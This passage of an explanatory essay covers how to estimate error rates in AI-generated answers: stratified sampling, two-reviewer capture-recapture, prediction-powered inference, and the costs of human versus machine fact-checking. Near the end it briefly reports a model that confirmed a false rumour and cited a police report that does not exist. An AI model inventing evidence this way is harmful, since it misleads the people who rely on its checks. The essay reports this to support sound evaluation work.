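This gives an error rate of 12%, with a margin of about 3.7 points, compared with about 4.5 points for a simple random sample of 200. Using 200 human checks to measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity gave a wider range, from 0% to 23%. The main advantage of this correction is that the organiser can reuse the measured sensitivity and specificity on later batches without more human checks, but only if the later errors are equally easy to spot.

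The most efficient split makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. For right-or-wrong labels, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. Here that means checking about 90 flagged answers and 110 passed ones. But the organiser doesn't know the error rates in advance, and a judge model's confidence can be a poor substitute for them.

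In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a judge's scores to decide where to put the human checks for 19 question-answering systems. The effect on the estimate's average squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about a group of answers, so the method cut the checks on that group from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting more simply, by grouping answers with similar scores and sampling each group in proportion to its size.

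Another reason to sample unevenly is that some errors do more harm than others. If 200 of 10,000 answers concern drug doses, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, too few to estimate their error rate usefully. The organiser could instead check 100 of the dose answers and 200 of the others. If 10 answers in each sample are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10% for doses and 5% for the rest, and the overall rate, weighted by group size, is 5.1%. The dose rate should be reported separately because it has little effect on the overall rate.

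Weighting can't correct a sample if some answers had no chance of being selected. For example, a sample drawn only from answers that users complained about contains no silent failures.

### Errors that neither reviewer found

Two reviewers who work separately on the same material can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 30, which suggests a sensitivity of about two thirds. If 40 is two thirds of the total, there are 60 errors:

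total errors = (found by first × found by second)/found by both = (40 × 30)/20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 50 to 70, even if the method's assumptions hold. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya. Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many in a second catch are marked.

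The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose there are another 40 errors that neither could find, perhaps because the only evidence is in a book that neither owns. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60, but the real total would be 100, with 50 errors unseen. The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, because errors that are easy for one reviewer are usually easy for the other, which makes the overlap larger.

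Two judge models can miss the same kind of error. In the manuscript study, neither Pixtral-Large nor Qwen2.5-VL caught a single reversed trend, so the overlap between their detections can't be used to estimate how many there were.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on numbers and the other on quotations, they might each find 30 errors with only 3 in common, which gives an implausible estimated total of 300. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. Pairing a person with a machine therefore helps find more errors, but the small overlap makes it a poor way to estimate how many are left.

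*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows with algebra that false alarms also raise the estimate. If 6 of the second reviewer's 30 findings are false alarms that the first reviewer didn't report, the correct estimate is 40 × 24/20 = 48 errors. Someone should therefore confirm the findings before counting them.

### Correcting a large machine-graded set

Machine grading gives a precise but biased estimate of the error rate. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, corrects that bias using a small human-graded sample, which on its own would give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. A judge model grades every answer, and people grade a random sample of the same answers. The method then adjusts the judge's overall error rate by the average difference between the human and judge grades on the sample.

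Suppose the judge flags 25% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300 of the 10,000, human reviewers find that 12% are wrong, while the judge flags 26%. The judge is 14 points too high on the sample, so the simplest version of the method subtracts 14 points from 25% and estimates an error rate of 11%.

The same calculation can start from the human figure. The judge flagged slightly more of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many wrong answers, so the human figure should come down a little. How far depends on how informative the judge is:

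estimate = human rate in sample + w × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

The simplest version sets w to 1, while setting it to 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.82, the best w here is about 0.33, and the estimate is 12% + 0.33 × (25% − 26%), or 11.7%.

The choice of w matters more than this small difference suggests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for each method. Applied to this judge and a very large machine-graded set, they show how many randomly chosen human checks each method needs for the same precision:

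| Method | Human checks needed |
|---|---|
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | about 1,220 |
| Prediction-powered inference with w = 1 | about 490 |
| Human checks alone | 300 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best w | about 240 |

With this judge, the first two methods are worse than ignoring the judge's labels. Prediction-powered inference also needs the human-checked sample to come from the same material as the machine-judged set. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, it became biased when the error rate differed between the two sets, while the correction from sensitivity and specificity did not.

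### How much labelling it saves

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule. With the best w and a very large machine-graded set, the share of human labels saved is about equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For right-or-wrong labels, this works out as:

share saved = r(1 − r) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²/(f(1 − f))

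Here r is the true error rate and f is the flagged rate. The result depends on how common errors are as well as on the judge:

| Judge | 50% of answers wrong | 11.7% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.78, specificity 0.82 | 36% saved | 20% saved | 5% saved |
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.98 | 87% saved | 80% saved | 46% saved |

When errors are rare, most of a mediocre judge's flags are false alarms, so they do little to locate the errors. The method therefore saves the least work on accurate models, whose error rates also require the largest samples to measure with any relative precision.

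Dorner and colleagues also found that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A weaker judge often marks an answer wrong because the judge itself is mistaken. In their experiments on two benchmarks, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A company testing its newest model may have no stronger judge.

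Other applications to judge models and similar automatic scores had mixed results:

- **Translation.** Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems on six datasets. With scores from a judge model alone, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels raised this to nearly 95%, with narrower intervals than human labels gave on their own.
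- **Choosing the better answer.** Liu and colleagues used judges' scores to correct human estimates on three preference datasets, which cut the squared error by about 5% to 38%. If they had already used the scores to group the answers before sampling, even the best linear correction cut it by only another 1% to 3.5%.
- **Chatbot Arena.** Lee and colleagues tested seven judges with the correction from sensitivity and specificity, and none beat spending the same labels on human grading alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did.
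- **Weak judges.** In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), prediction-powered inference with a tuned w helped only marginally because the judge's preferences had little correlation with people's.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the 1,000-answer example is just below the lower cutoff, at 0.198. Arawjo's software also does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels, because the best w is itself an estimate and can be badly wrong when the sample is tiny.

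All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If the reviewers catch only 80% of errors and raise no false alarms, an estimate of 11.7% should be about 14.6%. An organiser who has tested the reviewers with seeded errors can put their sensitivity and specificity into the same correction formula used for a machine check.

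## What checking costs and how to divide it between machines and people

The estimates in the previous section all depend on human labels, which are expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid a Japanese annotation company $14,632 to have three annotators check each of 1,952 claims, or about $2.50 per verdict and $7.50 per claim. Each verdict took about three minutes, for a total of 294 hours of work.

The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking every claim in an answer cost about $85:

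| Amount of checking | Three annotators | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | $85 | $28 |
| A sample of 1,000 answers | $85,000 | $28,000 |
| A service that gives a million answers a day | $85 million a day | $28 million a day |

These prices don't include the cost of searching for evidence. The annotators started with up to ten web pages per claim and stopped reading once a page settled the claim.

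Other reviews were far faster. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for detecting false claims, reports that people labelled about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. The difference probably comes from how much the reviewers had to read.

Even at that speed, checking a research agent's work takes a long time. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited 20 runs in which an agent planned its research, searched the web and wrote a report. The runs contained about 8,800 claims, actions and other units, and one pass over them took 25 to 50 person-hours. Two annotators worked separately in each of three rounds. If both checked every unit in every round, the audit took 150 to 300 person-hours, or at least seven per run.

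The annotators were testing an automatic evaluator, and in the first round they found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. Zhan and colleagues then revised the evaluator's instructions, and the figure fell to 46% and finally to 4%. They apparently used the same 20 runs each time, so the evaluator probably makes more mistakes on new runs.

### The price of a machine check

In 2024, SAFE's developers made an early comparison of machine and human costs. They ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts from model-written biographies that crowd workers had already labelled. SAFE's labels matched the crowd workers' on 72% of the facts, and SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the crowd workers. The developers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76 of them.

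The 72% figure measured agreement between SAFE and the crowd workers, so it didn't show how often either was right. The crowd workers had also used preselected Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore have come from better sources rather than better judgement.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, made a fairer comparison by giving three annotators full access to the internet. They labelled 786 facts from biographies, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of three automatic methods:

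| Method | Price per answer | Time per answer | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | $0.02 | 40 seconds | 70.0% |
| BAFE | $0.07 | 7 minutes | 89.3% |
| SAFE | $0.49 | 29 minutes | 84.5% |

BAFE, the researchers' own method, compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and runs a single web search only if the page doesn't support the fact. SAFE runs five searches per fact, which often return the same pages. At BAFE's price, checking a million answers a day would cost about $67,000, less than a thousandth of the bill for three annotators.

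Newer methods search even less. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to group related claims and search only when it was unsure of a claim in the group. It averaged 3.14 searches per answer, compared with 15.62 for VeriFastScore, a faster method based on VeriScore, and 106.9 for SAFE. On one benchmark, searching for every group nearly doubled the number of searches without improving the verdicts.

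But EAVer still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on the other. The older search-based methods accepted between 36% and 66%. Claude Opus 4.8, judging from memory, accepted 42% and 69%. Machine checking is now cheap enough to run on almost every answer, but the cheap methods in this comparison missed more than a third of the unsupported claims.

### Screening 1,000 answers

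The usual compromise is to have a machine screen every answer and people review the ones it flags. People should also review a random sample of the unflagged answers.

In the earlier example, the checker flagged 250 of 1,000 answers. Reviewing only those cuts the human work by three quarters, but 26 errors remain among the other 750. With one annotator at Niwa and colleagues' price, and assuming that the annotator catches every error, the two groups compare as follows:

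| Group | Answers | Cost of review | Errors | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | $7,100 | 91 | $78 |
| Unflagged | 750 | $21,200 | 26 | $815 |

Whether the unflagged answers are worth reviewing depends on how much harm a missed error does. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a "break-even defect cost", which is the time a shortcut saves divided by the number of extra errors it lets through. Skipping review of the 750 answers saves about 424 hours and lets 26 errors through, so the break-even cost is about 16 hours per error. Skipping it makes sense for a trivia app, where a mistake rarely wastes 16 hours of anyone's time, but probably not for legal advice.

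The organiser doesn't know that there are 26 errors, and only the random sample can reveal them. A sample of 20 unflagged answers has about an even chance of containing no errors, while a sample of 100 has about a 2% chance. With the larger sample, people still review only 350 answers instead of 1,000. If they find four errors in the 100, as in the earlier example, they would estimate 30 errors in all 750 unflagged answers, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 70.

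Checking the sample removes few of the errors, since more than 20 of the 26 will usually be outside it. It helps more if the errors found have a common cause. If three of the four found involve an old tax rate, the organiser can search the remaining answers for that rate.

Reviewers should get flagged and unflagged answers in one unlabeled queue, because they may check an answer less carefully if they know a machine passed it. Lijo tested a similar effect on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions said the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The reviewer was a single model, so the percentage doesn't carry over to people.

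### Which answers to send to people

Many systems send an answer to a person when the machine's confidence is low. EAVer's results are a reason to test that rule first. Its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Sending only the low-confidence claims to people would have skipped the medium-confidence ones, where EAVer was wrong most often. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make searches more precise. A claim such as "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" seems familiar, but the search results mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it.

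Evaluators can also use a small, cheap model's confidence to decide which claims to send to a larger, more expensive one. Zhan and colleagues accepted the small model's verdict when its confidence was above 99%. This covered about 40% of the claims in two tests, and overall accuracy was slightly higher than when the large model judged every claim. On scientific claims, however, about one in ten of the small model's confident verdicts was wrong.

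The same approach failed in Song, Yan and colleagues' *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks whether comments in peer reviews misstate the paper under review. A cheap model scored every comment, and GPT-5.5 then judged the 70% scored as most suspicious. This cost about three quarters as much as using GPT-5.5 for every comment and was less accurate in all three fields tested. In one field the cheap model did no better than chance, so the comments GPT-5.5 never saw were effectively a random 30%.

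Song and colleagues got better results by dividing the work on each comment. GPT-5.5 rewrote the comment as explicit claims without reading the paper, and the cheap model compared those claims with the paper. In the best setting for each field, this was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 and cost a third to a half as much. Both systems had AUROC scores between 63 and 69 out of 100, which is too low for either to work alone.

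Another rule is to send an item to a person when two checkers disagree. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the savings for reading 10,000 scanned assessment forms. People alone would take 74 hours and cost $1,480. Running two models and having people verify the doubtful cases would take 26.7 hours of human work and cost $722 in total. One model alone would cost $122. The savings may be smaller in fact-checking, and the rule is riskier there because two models can share a misconception.

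Potential harm affects how rare errors must be before checking stops being worthwhile. In Lijo's model, a reviewer should start checking an answer if the chance that it contains an error is above:

threshold = minutes needed to find an error/(minutes lost if it gets through − minutes needed to fix it)

If checking an answer takes 5 minutes on average, fixing an error takes 10, and missing one wastes 600, checking saves time when more than 0.85% of answers are wrong. If missing an error wastes 6,000 minutes, that threshold falls to 0.08%. Showing that a model's error rate is below the first threshold takes about 350 checked answers without an error, and the second takes about 3,600. Few organisations can estimate how much time every mistake would waste, so a simpler rule is to have people check every answer about drug doses, court deadlines or other subjects where errors do serious damage.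 The program that sorts answers by subject will also make mistakes, so people should check a random sample of answers from all subjects too.

The last rule is to check only the claims that directly answer the question. In Niwa and colleagues' data, this would cut the cost per answer from $85 to about $21. Those claims made up 25% of all claims and 28% of the refuted ones, so the rule finds hardly more errors per dollar than checking claims at random. But the errors it finds are in what the user asked about, and the models Niwa and colleagues tested were worse at checking these claims than the others.

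I expect a combination to work best for most services, with people reviewing every high-harm answer first, then the flagged direct answers, then as many other flagged answers as the budget allows. The random sample needs a separate budget, or a long queue of flagged answers will leave no time for it.

### Trials of assisted review

Machines can also help the people who review. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, asked 48 people with different levels of education to judge whether Chinese news claims were true. Some worked alone, and others could use web search, GPT-4o or both. These are the accuracy figures for claims from after GPT-4o's training data ended:

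| Help available | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 66.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Web search | 72.3% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 76.7% | 79.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

GPT-4o alone scored 71%. Guo and colleagues write that help from GPT-4o consistently beat web search, but it didn't for the undergraduates in this table, or for the master's students on older claims. Each figure comes from only three people, so a gap of one or two points means little. Every kind of help beat working alone by at least six points in every group, which is a more convincing result.

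*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which a model wrote critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

Assistance can also save time. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), model suggestions cut the average time per item by 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, though the task was to label opinions in text, which is quicker than checking a fact. The paper also cites a 2024 study that halved experts' work on factual claims by accepting GPT-4's label whenever its answers were consistent, a rule that also accepts any error the model repeats consistently.

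A time saving means little without a count of the errors that got through. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, which contains two wrong figures. One checks the brief and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes it and finishes in six minutes without checking it.

Counting review time can also make a time saving much smaller. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper reports a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 when an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Lijo calculates that even if GPT-5 never failed, expert review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

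How the machine's opinion reaches the reviewer may also matter. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that collecting human and AI judgements independently and then combining them improved accuracy. In one of its datasets, ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 90% of false headlines but called 20% of true headlines false and was unsure about another 65%, so a reviewer who followed it would have doubted most of the true headlines.

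### Limits that money does not remove

Some fields have very few people who can check an answer. A broadcaster can hire more journalists, but perhaps only a few dozen people in the world know the literature on one resistance gene well enough to notice a subtle mistake, and they have other work. Recchia and colleagues say that accurate labels for errors in long expert reasoning are expensive and slow to produce.

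Other claims lack accessible evidence. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not settle 29% of the claims, although only two of the 1,913 claims had no candidate pages. One unsettled claim cited sources close to the matter as saying that there had been a non-public agreement. Hiring a fourth annotator to read the same pages wouldn't help. The project also excluded pages behind a login or paywall, and it excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken too much time. More money could remove those restrictions, but it would not give annotators access to evidence that the parties to an agreement keep secret.

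Facts also change after someone has checked them. Niwa and colleagues' 85 questions included 21 whose answers could change within a year and 18 whose answers could change over a longer period. If a sample of 1,000 answers has the same mix, rechecking the quarter that could change within a year would cost about $21,000 each time. Election rules are a current example. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

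Some languages have too few trusted sources to check answers against. Niwa and colleagues could build their list of trusted sites from Japan's newspaper association, its stock exchange and web domains reserved for verified organisations. A language spoken mainly in villages may have none of these. Guo and colleagues chose Chinese partly because they knew of few other languages with authoritative published explanations of why claims are true or false. Even in Chinese, the models did badly on some local knowledge, answering 19% of 100 lunar calendar questions correctly.

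### Raters under time pressure

Large AI companies pay thousands of people to rate answers, but many of these raters have little time to check facts. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in *The Guardian* on raters who work on Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic. According to Briefly's summary, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, one rater had to complete dozens of tasks a day at about ten minutes each. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that the raters earn $16 to $21 an hour.

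At those wages, ten minutes of checking costs about $3. In that time, one of Niwa and colleagues' annotators could have checked about three claims, with the pages already collected. An average answer would have taken 34 minutes. A rater who has ten minutes for an answer with more than about three claims has to skip some or judge them by how they sound.

Google told the newspaper that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms or models. Even if the ratings only measure performance, hurried raters who miss errors will make the systems look more accurate than they are. *The Guardian* spoke to ten current and former employees, so their experience may not be typical of the thousands who do this work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, also covers time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation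 standards among American data workers.

The instructions raters receive can matter as much as the time they have. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that raters of Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes, and that their guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." According to Android Authority, Gemini raters later had instructions to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that they could no longer skip such prompts and had to rate the parts they understood.

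Raters under pressure may also hand the work to a machine. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI uses human raters and that raters used AI to cheat. When this happens, a company pays human rates for machine labels. It may then compare a judge model with those labels, find high agreement and wrongly conclude that people have confirmed the judge's verdicts. Seeded errors that common chatbots are known to miss could help detect this.

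### Whether models should replace human auditors

The case for replacing human checkers with machines is stronger than it was in 2024. Machines cost far less, don't get tired and can check every answer. The experts' unaided results in *DeepFact* also showed that people are less reliable than their role as the standard of truth suggests. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with search tools matched the reference labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested AI-written notes on X, where users rate notes that correct or add context to posts. It concludes that AI-assisted fact-checking works at scale on a real platform, although people and models have different strengths that are "not easily substituted".

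The opposing evidence is partly out of date. Recchia and colleagues found in March 2025 that experts beat the best models on some error-finding tasks, but current models are much stronger. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) doubted that AI could put a claim in context or tell what a speaker had implied. Most knew of no suitable tools for writing fact-checking articles, so their doubts were largely predictions.

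Other objections still hold. A model can invent evidence. In Guo and colleagues' tests, one confirmed a rumour that a butcher had killed 12 people and cited a police report, but the police had found no such case. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's guidance, which sets out a method for auditing judge models.

An audit by another model with the same blind spots would miss the same errors. Two people found the 71% discrepancy rate in Zhan and colleagues' first round by going through the evaluator's work unit by unit. Without that audit, the team could have published the evaluator's scores with no sign of a problem.

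A machine can reasonably replace most of the people who label routine claims if it does better than they do on a test with known answers. If it replaced all of them, nobody would be left to notice when its sensitivity fell, for example after a model update. The people who remain should review the random sample and the answers where an error could do serious harm, with enough time to open the sources. They can also get evidence that isn't on any web page, as the *Times* did when it asked Kara Swisher whether she had said the words attributed to her in Rosenbaum's book.
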